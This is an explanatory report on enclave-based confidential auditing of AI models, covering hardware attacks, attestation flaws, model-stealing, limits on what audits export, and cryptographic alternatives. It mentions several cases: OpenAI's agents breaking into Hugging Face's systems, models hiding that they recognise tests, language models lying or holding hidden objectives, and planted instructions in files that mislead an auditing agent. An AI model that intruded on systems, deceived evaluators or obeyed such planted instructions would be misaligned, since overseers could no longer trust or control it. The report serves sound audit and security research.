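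Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding switched on, and recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine. The signing code, from the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL, was constant-time. Even constant-time code does not protect a secret from someone who can see repeated ciphertext.

Both manufacturers replied on the day of the disclosure. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP is not designed to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope, and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. The news site CyberInsider reported that the vendors were evaluating mitigations, which contradicts AMD's bulletin.

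A software update cannot solve the problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. Its older SGX processors for personal computers encrypted data differently at every write, but that design protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and servers needed up to a terabyte. Intel has discontinued that design, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026".

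AMD has done somewhat more about a related attack, in which two addresses secretly map to the same memory location. Its firmware now checks for this when the machine starts and reports the result in the attestation. However, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that a cheap interposer for older DDR4 memory evaded this check. For now, the remedies restrict which machines people trust. Some services verify that a processor is in a known data centre, and Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, a list of approved processors.

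Some attacks need only software, not physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes one on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attack exploited flaws in the small security processor that manages the enclaves' keys, and extracted the secret from which that processor derives its attestation keys. Refusing Milan machines avoids this attack, but the attack shows that a remote intruder can extract even a processor's most closely guarded secret.

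TEE.fail reads the main processor's memory, so a model in a GPU's sealed memory is less exposed to direct probing. Keeping the model there does not protect the weights if the developer's key service has already accepted a forged attestation.

### Traffic between GPUs

When a large model is spread over many GPUs, an observer can also monitor the messages that the GPUs exchange. After the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues left the timing of these messages for further research.

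Later enclave audits have not settled the question. The Gemini pilot used a single GPU, so no messages passed between GPUs. Pour Demain's test used eight Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt this traffic, but Tinfoil's account of the test does not cover what an observer could learn from it. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the messages, which hides their contents but not necessarily their size and timing.

Oblivious memory access does not hide the timing or size of messages between GPUs. In a dense model, both depend mainly on the architecture and the length of the text, so they reveal more about the model than about the auditor's questions. In a mixture-of-experts model with its experts on different GPUs, the auditor's questions can also affect how much traffic each GPU receives, because they influence which experts the router chooses. The host is the most likely observer, but when a model runs on several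 machines, whoever operates the network between them may also see the traffic.

### Leaving most of the model outside the enclave

Before GPU enclaves were available, designers wanted the speed of a GPU without trusting it. They kept a small part of the work in the enclave, disguised the rest, and sent it to an ordinary GPU. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke several of these designs in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

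In the first kind of design, the GPU holds the weights in a scrambled order that only the enclave knows. Suppose the GPU has to multiply a list of intermediate values, a, by a matrix of weights, W. The enclave adds a list of random numbers, m, to a, and the GPU returns (a + m)W. The enclave subtracts mW to get aW. If m were completely new each time, the GPU's owner would learn nothing about a.

But computing mW takes as much work as computing aW, so the enclave would gain nothing by using the GPU. The designers' shortcut was to prepare a few random lists n₁ to n_K in advance, together with their products n₁W to n_KW, and to mix them in new proportions each time:

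m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_Kn_K.

The product mW is then the same combination of the prepared products, which the enclave can compute quickly. However, the masks are far less random than they look. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, each mask contains 14,336 numbers, but with K = 10 every mask is a combination of the same ten lists, so the masks vary in only ten directions. In three dimensions with K = 1, all the masks would lie along one line and would not hide anything at right angles to it. An attacker who works out the ten directions can remove the masks, recover the secret order and unscramble the weights.

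Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about six minutes, and showed that the method scales to a model with 405 billion weights. They attacked their own simulations of the published designs, assuming that the attacker controlled the host and the GPU and that the enclave was perfect, with no side channels. Oblivious code inside the enclave would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker used only the numbers that the enclave deliberately sent out. The flaw was in the cryptographic design, which reused secret material that is safe only when used once.

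They also broke a second kind of design, in which the enclave checks that the GPU is computing correctly by hiding test calculations with known answers among the real ones. The enclave builds these tests from a few prepared lists in the same way, so an attacker could recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify everything else. In an audit, the host could then change the model's results without the auditor noticing.

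Generating new masks every time would fix this, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. With a prompt of 128 tokens, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds instead of 3.61. The attack applies to proposals that would save money by using ordinary GPUs with the same shortcut. Audits that run the whole model in a confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU, such as the Gemini pilot and the 2024 trial, are not vulnerable to it because they don't need such masks.

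### Faults found by reviewers

Enclaves also fail because of mistakes in their software. In 2025 Google and Intel examined version 1.5 of the TDX module, the Intel program that stands between the host and its confidential virtual machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that gave the host full control of a confidential virtual machine, and four more that leaked the module's confidential memory. Until Intel fixed the first flaw, Premise 2 was false on the affected machines, and the host needed neither an interposer nor a side channel.

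Intel had fixed all five by the time the review appeared in February 2026, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. The review did not cover attacks on access patterns. Version 1.5 had added almost 35,000 lines of code to the module, largely to let running virtual machines move between computers. An audit that runs once and shuts down does not need this feature, but its security still depends on the module that contains it.

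Participants can use attestation to refuse outdated software, but only if they check it correctly. WhatsApp's Private Inference, which summarises users' encrypted messages, combines AMD's SEV-SNP with NVIDIA's protected GPUs, as the 2024 audit trial did. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes 28 issues that the firm found before the service launched, eight of them of high severity. Several concerned attestation:

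- The system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used them to run other code without changing the fingerprint.
- The fingerprint also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware. A hostile hypervisor could have used false tables to gain access to protected memory.
- The system believed the firmware's own statement of its version, when it should have checked AMD's signed certificate. Compromised old firmware could therefore have passed as new.
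- The attestation contained no fresh random number, so someone who had broken into one enclave could have reused its attestation indefinitely.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four before launch. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and gave reasons for each. Trail of Bits regards the faults as implementation gaps rather than basic flaws in enclaves, and expects other systems to repeat them. Oblivious code does not protect against these four faults, because each would have let an attacker bypass the program that both sides had approved.

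NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute found less serious problems. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on it and reported 11 findings, three rated medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium findings could have let an attacker overload the service, and the third was the timing leak. However, the review excluded the AMD enclave platform that part of the service runs on, so it is not evidence about the hardware.

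Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google designs the chips that run the models and controls the system that authorises the servers. Outsiders could check the software only if Google gave them access to its internal systems, although Google plans to open more of the software to inspection. These arrangements protect users well against a rogue employee, but they would give less protection to an auditor testing Google's own model.

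## What the results of an audit reveal about the model

Even if the hardware is sound, the code is oblivious and no side channel leaks anything useful, the developer still reveals whatever the auditor can infer from the result. Better hardware cannot reduce this leakage. Premise 5 of the strong claim for enclave audits addresses it by assuming that the released result reveals little about the weights.

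The definition of secure computation, which *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* traces to Andrew Yao's 1982 work, permits this loss. In the ideal case, both sides give their secrets to a perfectly trustworthy third party, who computes the agreed answer and announces it. A real system is secure if it reveals nothing beyond that answer.

The auditor receives y = f(w, q), where w is the model's weights, q is the auditor's questions and f is the agreed computation. The auditor may infer anything about w that follows from y and q. If the two sides agreed on f(w, q) = w, an enclave that handed over the complete weights would satisfy the definition. The developer's protection therefore depends on f, which the developer accepts when it approves the auditor's code.

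### Counting the bits

A report with n possible versions carries at most log₂ n bits of information. An auditor who asks 1,000 questions and learns whether the model passed each one receives one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible reports, so the report carries at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. It carries less if the outcomes are predictable. If everyone already expected the model to pass each question with 95% probability, independently of the others, the report would carry about 286 bits on average. If the enclave releases only the number of passes, there are 1,001 possible reports and the limit falls to about 10 bits.

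Activations are much larger. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers (the model's width) for every token. At 16 bits per number, one such activation vector takes up about 16 kilobytes, so the vectors for a million tokens take up about 16 gigabytes. For comparison, a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte.

| What leaves the enclave | Most information it can carry | How many would equal the size of the weights |
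|---|---|---|
| Number of passes out of 1,000 | About 10 bits | 800 billion |
| 1,000 separate pass-or-fail results | 1,000 bits | 8 billion |
| One activation vector | 16 kilobytes | 61 million |
| The same vector for a million tokens | 16 gigabytes | 61 |

An auditor who has received 16 gigabytes cannot have a complete copy of a terabyte of weights, unless the weights contain a great deal of redundancy. Even a cruder copy with four bits per weight would require about 30 times that much data. But receiving more than a terabyte wouldn't necessarily give the auditor the weights. Recording activations from 80 layers instead of one would produce 1.3 terabytes for the same million tokens, and much of that would reflect the text or repeat what other activations had already revealed.

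A limit on output size restricts what an audit can leak about the weights, even if the auditor's hidden scoring code is dishonest. A list of approved functions can't do this, because it doesn't control what information a permitted output encodes. A score stored as an ordinary 64-bit number can hold eight one-byte weights. Rounded to a whole percentage, the score has only 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits.

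The developer has to apply the limit to the running total of information that the answers reveal. In the two millionaires puzzle, thirty one-bit answers were enough to reveal a bank balance. Several auditors could also pool their results, so a separate limit for each would understate what they could learn together.

### One layer recovered from output probabilities

A model's outputs can reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent less than $20 to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which turns the model's last internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from an unknown linear transformation. The researchers had OpenAI's permission and used only the access of a paying customer.

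"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the exact width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI confirmed both widths. The paper estimates that recovering the final layer would cost up to $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. The researchers did not recover that layer because they wanted to protect the weights.

The final layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 65B, on which Carlini and colleagues also tested their method, it has about 262 million weights (32,000 × 8,192), or 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond a single layer, and left open whether it threatened developers more than the older practice of training an imitation on a model's answers.

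The recovery depended on two features of the interface. One returned the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and the other let customers raise or lower the chance of tokens they chose. With both features, the recovery cost about a tenth as much as with the second alone. After learning of the result, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

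*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that major models no longer allow the specific queries used for the 2024 result, but that other ways of obtaining the same scores may remain. Common interfaces still return some output probabilities, for up to 20 tokens at each step according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), whereas the 2024 work used interfaces that returned them for five.

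Researchers have also recovered secrets other than layers, some of them before the 2024 result. The recovered secrets listed in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) include the method a model uses to choose its next token and the prompts developers use to adapt it, as well as the final layer. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) used output probabilities to recover hidden prompts. If a developer places confidential instructions ahead of the auditor's questions, the auditor could recover them in the same way.

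Boyle and colleagues propose adding noise to the scores. A secret key and the model's internal state determine the noise, so the same question always gets the same noise and an outsider cannot remove it by asking repeatedly. In their experiments, this hid the model's width but reduced quality. In an audit, the noise would also distort the probabilities the auditor wanted to measure. The auditor's program could instead use the exact probabilities inside the enclave and release only a summary.

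The risk depends on how much each answer contains as well as on the number of questions. Finding ada's width through OpenAI's interface took up to two million queries. Finding the width of Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose scores the researchers could see in full, took slightly more than 2,048. A query limit that is safe for an auditor who sees ordinary answers may be far too high for one with grey-box access.

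### Why a few bits can be sensitive

OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. That width is a whole number below 65,536, so it fits in 16 bits. The researchers did publish the widths of ada and babbage, which OpenAI had retired by then.

A model's width is useful to a competitor because it often correlates with the model's total size. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights file or the serving code can be highly sensitive. An auditor who receives one complete activation vector learns the width by counting the numbers in it.

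Some secrets take up a single bit, such as whether the developer trained the model on a particular company's documents. An audit can also release many bits while revealing little that was secret. A million words of ordinary answers take far more bits to record than the model's width does, but if the model is already on sale, the auditor could have bought similar answers without an enclave.

The number of bits therefore limits how much anyone can copy, but the developer must separately judge how much harm each fact could do. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a project of the British defence and security think tank RUSI, addresses this second question by comparing levels of access with the risks each creates. The project argues that security concerns should not prevent evaluations that are critical for safety.

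Developers should be particularly careful about revealing gradients. In 2019, Milli and colleagues showed that someone who could obtain the gradients of a simple two-layer network could copy it almost bit for bit (cited by Carlini and colleagues). Neither that method nor its successors work on commercial language models, partly because those models are much larger and more complicated. Another obstacle is that the usual interfaces give only low-precision outputs, but a developer would remove it by giving an auditor precise internal values.

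### Designs with a controlled exit

Tlaie and Farrell argued in 2025 for outside audits that look inside the model. They described the threats to both sides when an auditor works remotely, possible technical safeguards, and the next steps towards using them. Their paper did not include a working system.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a design with three layers. The first is the enclave itself. The second is a standard connection, called the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, that gives the auditor's program signals from inside the model without the raw weights. The third is a controlled export stage that limits what can leave, and so how much of the model an auditor could extract.

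For example, an auditor might want to know whether a developer had removed dangerous knowledge from a model or had only taught it to refuse. The auditor's program could collect activations through the interface and train a small detector on them inside the enclave. The export stage would then release the detector's accuracy at identifying the supposedly missing knowledge, perhaps rounded to a whole percentage, while the activations stayed inside the enclave.

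Pour Demain's design is similar, and also restricts and monitors exports. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists restricted input and output channels, attestation and memory encryption among the main elements of confidential computing for AI.

The parts are at different stages.

| Part | What exists | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with protected GPUs | Commercial hardware, which the ICML design rates as ready for production | Nothing specific to deeper audits |
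| Reading activations | An open-source tool, which Pour Demain ran on GLM-5.1 in an enclave | A faster version for enclaves |
| Standard interface for internal signals | A concrete design | Building it and testing it on real models |
| Controlled export | Pour Demain's demonstration of access controls | Evidence of how much an auditor could still extract |

The last gap matters most for Premise 5. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain demonstrated its access controls, but they describe no attempt to extract more information than the rules were meant to allow. GLM-5.1's weights were already public, so the trial put no developer's secrets at risk. The ICML design paper analyses the remaining risks in theory and proposes a small pilot facility as the next step.

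The export rules also have to fit the type of signal. A limit on bytes suits a list of test results but is a weaker safeguard for gradients, because a small amount of gradient data might reveal a sensitive detail. Under either design, somebody who understands both the model and the test has to decide which summaries are harmless.

### What tighter limits cost the auditor

A developer could make Premise 5 nearly true by releasing only a single pass-or-fail result. Whether the audit would still be useful depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could use and how much of the audited model it could see.

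In the first task, the probe estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This is unsurprising, because the difference depends only on the model's outputs. An enclave could compute it and release that one number, and the auditor would lose almost nothing.

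In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe that saw only the classifier's final prediction did no better than guessing. Access to internal values helped, because the substituted answer no longer fitted the input. If the model runs in an enclave, both sides have checked the code, and the attestation is genuine, the developer cannot swap the answers, so the auditor needs less access to rule out a swap.

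The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 replies, without internal layers | 0.90 |
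| 100 replies, with one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 replies, with one internal layer | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, although results for one of the four models, Mistral, kept improving with deeper access.

For these probes, Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and reduced the average to 256 numbers, which take up 512 bytes per reply at 16 bits per number. The full vectors for a 100-token reply from a model with a width of 8,192 would take up 1.6 megabytes, 3,200 times as much. If the probe ran inside the enclave and released only its verdicts, 3,000 replies would produce 3,000 bits. So when the type of lie is known, a strict export limit need not make the audit much weaker.

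The probes did much worse on types of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one new type, in which a model picks a different answer because the user mentioned a harmful purpose, two of the models' probes scored slightly below 0.5. More access sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

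An auditor therefore cannot rely on a low count of lies from a lie detector prepared in advance and run in the enclave. Someone has to examine the cases where the detector fails, which may mean reading the model's replies and looking at its activations. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to the ordinary interface did not. Such a search proceeds by trial and error, so an export rule written before it starts may exclude evidence that turns out to matter.

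The same problem arises without an enclave. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Such terms protect a developer's secrets well but leave investigators little freedom to follow unexpected leads.

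The study is limited because its first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs, and the language models in its main test lied because they were instructed to. Better methods might also extract more information from the deeper layers. The results suggest that the two sides should negotiate the export rule separately for each test, since a developer can sometimes offer more queries in place of deeper access.

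Some tests that use the model's internals also need to release little information about them. Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have white-box access so that they can deal with models that recognise when they are being tested, including models that do not mention this in their written reasoning. One method is to alter the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes. The auditor's program could do this inside the enclave and release only the answers, or a count of how many changed. The developer would still have to approve which alterations the auditor could make, because a model altered in this way may give answers that its safety training would normally prevent.

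## Whom each side must trust, and the alternatives to an enclave

Most of the leaks in an enclave audit are visible only to the host, the party that operates the machine. Whose secret is most at risk therefore depends on who the host is. An audit could run on the developer's cloud, on a neutral company's cloud, on the auditor's premises or in a government facility.

### Who operates the machine

| Location | Host | Secret most exposed to the host |
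|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Developer | The auditor's questions |
| Neutral cloud | A company with no part in the audit | The questions through memory addresses, and the weights if the hardware fails |
| Auditor's premises | Auditor | The weights |
| Government facility | A government or its contractor | Both, especially the weights of a foreign developer |

A developer that hosts the enclave on its own cloud controls the hypervisor and can send staff into the data centre with instruments. It already has the weights, so the enclave mainly protects the auditor, who has the most reason in this arrangement to insist on oblivious code.

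The 2024 trial used a neutral host, Microsoft's Azure cloud. A neutral host has less to gain than the developer from seeing the auditor's questions, but the developer has to put its weights on another company's machine. A cloud company that competes with the developer, or owns part of it, also has its own reasons to look at the weights or the questions.

If the enclave is on the auditor's premises, the auditor's questions are safe but the weights are at risk. An auditor who could forge attestations, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could obtain the key to the weights. Without an enclave, carelessness alone can leak the weights. RUSI cites LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

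The same problem arises in a government facility, where the host is more powerful. Gloria Z points out that a state may have early physical access to the data centre, large intelligence services and influence over chip manufacturers. This undermines the assumption that the host and the manufacturer will not collude. If the developer and the government are in different countries, Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable to rely only on manufacturers based in one of them.

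A leak would also hurt the developer more than the auditor, because the auditor can write new questions, at some expense, while the developer cannot undo the theft of its weights. Developers will therefore tend to insist on running audits on their own machines, which exposes the auditor's questions the most.

### The Gemini evaluation as a test case

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave. In the Gemini evaluation, Google was both the developer and the cloud operator, so the auditors had to trust Intel and NVIDIA not to help it defeat the enclave.

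The auditors also had to trust Google, because its own services signed and verified the attestation. Google could in principle have vouched for a false enclave without the manufacturers' help. The auditors' remaining protection was the separation within Google between the DeepMind staff, who might have benefited from seeing the auditors' questions, and the cloud staff, who might have been able to obtain them.

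The public accounts describe this protection differently. Isaac and colleagues say that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, while OpenMined says only that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts and responses. OpenMined's narrower wording fits the evidence better. The technical paper describes no internal rules separating the two groups, although a large cloud company presumably has some.

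Google also had good reason not to look. It sells protected machines to other customers, and being caught would have damaged that business as well as the evaluation. This commercial incentive was probably enough for a test of a small model already on sale. It would be less reassuring if a bad result could stop the release of a company's most important model.

If the test moved to another company's cloud, Google would no longer host it, but Google would have to trust that company with its weights. A smaller change would be for the auditors to check the attestation themselves against the manufacturers' certificates, and the weights could then stay where they are. Trask and colleagues already include this check in their standard.

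### What stands in the way

Trask and colleagues regard legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, now that the hardware adds so little overhead. Their case is strongest when compared with present practice, where the developer can read the auditor's questions. They also address worries about the manufacturers' closed firmware. The firmware is identical for every customer, so an operator cannot give one victim a doctored version, and the attestation includes its version number, so an auditor can refuse an old one.

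*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. None of them offered enclave-protected inference through its ordinary model interface, although the underlying hardware was on the market. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology, and expects that integration would take two to three years.

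This is a good argument if the danger is an accidental leak or a curious employee, but a weaker one if the danger is a determined host, because refusing old firmware would not have stopped the TEE.fail attack.

Gloria Z, whose essay comes from a governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers the hardware the hardest part to audit. A company can publish its source code and let anyone rebuild it, but outsiders cannot see how a manufacturer designed and made a chip. A few companies also generate and certify the secret keys inside the chips, and anyone who held those keys could forge attestations. An inspector could be let into the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspector.

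Gloria Z separates this from problems that engineers know how to work on. Software bugs and side channels are numerous, but she expects years of testing and repair to reduce them. Reproducible software and open chip designs need money and cooperation. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security chips, some of which have reached commercial products. The origin of the keys has no settled solution, though spreading trust over several parties' keys would help. Gloria Z is still optimistic, because companies that sell private AI services have a commercial reason to make their systems easier to audit.

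Purpose-built hardware is another possibility. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would guarantee to both sides that an evaluation reveals only its final result. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a version in which a separate processor, sealed in with the AI chip, checks everything that enters or leaves it. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before they are widely used. Ansari also argues that such hardware only needs to reveal tampering reliably, like the seals nuclear inspectors rely on. Evidence of tampering would help with physical attacks on the host's machine, but it would not reveal that a manufacturer had secretly copied a key.

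RUSI is more concerned about evaluations that never happen because developers fear for their secrets. Its framework, published in May 2026 with funding from Google, draws on 39 experts. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
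| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium |

Even ordinary questioning carries some risk, because someone can train an imitation of the model on its answers. RUSI concludes that developers should match their precautions to the kind of access instead of refusing all deep access. Many of the precautions are routine, such as login credentials that expire when the evaluation ends. This argument is a persuasive reply to a developer who cites security in general terms. However, RUSI's ratings are expert judgements, which it calls indicative. They also mostly concern the developer's secrets, so they are less useful to an auditor deciding whether to send its questions.

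These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different adversaries. Trask and colleagues focus mainly on companies with reputations to protect, Gloria Z on states that might cheat on a treaty, and RUSI on thieves, insiders and careless handling. An enclave good enough for a commercial benchmark may be inadequate for verifying a treaty.

### Working at the developer's office

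An auditor can avoid the enclave by working on the developer's premises under supervision. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the auditor can have as much access as the developer permits. The main drawback is the staff time it takes. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in worked roughly this way at OpenAI's offices.

When an evaluation runs on the developer's computers, the evaluator's questions are hard to keep secret because the developer can watch the work. Bucknall and colleagues find that current methods of outside evaluation are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator's privacy. Evaluators can also lack independence. Trask and colleagues note that those who obtain copies of the weights tend to have close relationships with the developer, for example as employees.

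### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. For an audit, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The developer then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the answer came from the committed weights. The auditor can check the proof quickly and does not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

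Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one inference with Llama 2 7B, using a system called zkLLM. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by the time they need per weight and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Multiplying by the number of weights gives the time per token:

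| System | Picoseconds per weight and token | Time per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | 0.39 s for 13 billion weights | Yes |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | 18 ms for 32 billion active weights | Yes |
| Sable | 0.48–0.75 | 15–24 ms for 32 billion weights | No |

Part of the improvement comes from newer GPUs. FlashProve's figure is for a mixture-of-experts model and counts only the weights active for each token. Its time for 32 billion weights was calculated from that rate, not measured.

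In Lee and colleagues' tests, an ordinary H100 processed 25,000 tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model, or about 0.005 picoseconds per weight per token. By that rough comparison, FlashProve takes about a hundred times as long as processing the text alone. An audit of 10,000 questions, with 500 tokens per question and answer combined, would need about 25 hours of proving on one GPU, which is practical if the audit is important.

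A commercial product may follow soon. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced in August 2026 that it could prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100. This rate, about 0.6 picoseconds per weight per token, is close to FlashProve's. Attestable's system rounds the numbers in matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers, so an auditor would be testing a slightly different model. Proofs remain slow without a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 57 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor for a model with only 0.27 billion weights.

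*Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a much lighter method, which proves only the values along one path through the network. It takes a few milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a developer would have to limit the number of proofs, just as it would limit the results of an enclave audit.

Zero-knowledge proofs protect the weights and guard the auditor against a developer who secretly tests a different model. They don't make the evaluation double-blind, because the developer has to run the model to make the proof and therefore still sees the questions. This has replaced speed as the main objection to using them in audits.

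### Computing on hidden data

Two other cryptographic methods can hide both the weights and the questions. In multi-party computation, each side splits its secret numbers into shares that look random. In a simplified example, the developer could split the weight 7 into 3,912 and −3,905, keep one and send the other to the auditor. Both sides then compute on their shares and combine only the final results. Each side can add its shares on its own, but multiplication requires the two computers to exchange messages, and a model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token.

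Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. The auditor would encrypt its questions, and the developer would run its model on them and return encrypted answers that only the auditor could read. Because the question stays encrypted while the developer's program runs, the memory addresses the program uses cannot depend on the question's content. This removes the address leak without ORAM, unless the designers reveal something, such as which experts a model uses, to save computation.

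Neither method requires trusting a chip manufacturer, but both are still too slow for routine audits of the largest models. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, consider both methods infeasible for large, loosely defined tasks. Gloria Z reports that researchers generally find enclaves more practical than homomorphic encryption for private AI services. Ordinary versions of these methods don't show that the developer used the right weights, so an auditor would also need proof of that.

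### An AI model as go-between

Shumailov and colleagues propose that a trusted AI model could replace a human intermediary. Both sides would agree on the model, its instructions, what each side may submit and what the model may output. The model would read the private material, answer and retain nothing. It could judge matters that are hard to express as a formal calculation, such as whether a company's safety tests follow its published policy.

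In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a system in which an AI agent, designed to run in an enclave, can list, search and read a company's private files. An outsider may ask the agent up to 40 questions, and it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session reveals at most 80 bits.

Rowstron tried the system on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. When the outsider had the wrong paper, the system correctly reported every time that the code did not match it. The system also answered three questions that do not depend on the paper, about whether the code was complete, well made and cryptographically sound. Even so, 18 of the 63 answers to these questions (29%) changed when the paper did. Rowstron describes this as less than 20% of the answers, which is true of all 105 answers in the experiment.

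The trial did not test the privacy protection. Rowstron emulated the enclave on an ordinary processor and used a remote Gemini model, whose provider could see the code the agent read. The design also gives the company an encrypted log that includes all the auditor's questions. Because the company can open this log, the design protects the company's files much better than it protects the auditor's methods. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tested a related go-between on Intel TDX, with a second model from a different developer as a monitor.

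A company could also hide instructions in its files to mislead the agent. Rowstron relies on a signed record of everything the agent read, which would expose the trick afterwards but might not prevent it. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that using an open model makes such tricks easier to prepare, because the company can practise on its own copy. A go-between in an enclave can also leak information through the enclave's side channels, and Rowstron leaves ORAM for its weights and activations to future work.

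| Method | Are the questions secret from the developer? | Main cost | Depth of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Yes, if the hardware holds and the code is oblivious | A few per cent for ordinary queries, more for reading activations | Up to white-box |
| Supervised work on site | Usually not | Staff time | Up to white-box |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | About 100 times the computation | Answers, or other calculations agreed in advance |
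| Multi-party computation or homomorphic encryption | Yes | Too slow for routine use on large models | Mostly answers |
| AI go-between | Not in Rowstron's design | 20 to 85 minutes per set of files | Files and records, through very short answers |

All five methods can keep the weights from the auditor, although in an on-site audit this depends on the developer's supervision. For a large model, only an enclave can currently keep the auditor's questions secret and allow deep access to the model at a reasonable cost. Zero-knowledge proofs could complement the enclave by showing that the model inside it is the one the developer sells, so the auditor would not have to rely on the attestation alone.

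### What current rules require

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safety measures. The commitment, as RUSI quotes it, mentions neither enclaves nor side channels, and RUSI notes that the code does not define what appropriate access means in practice.

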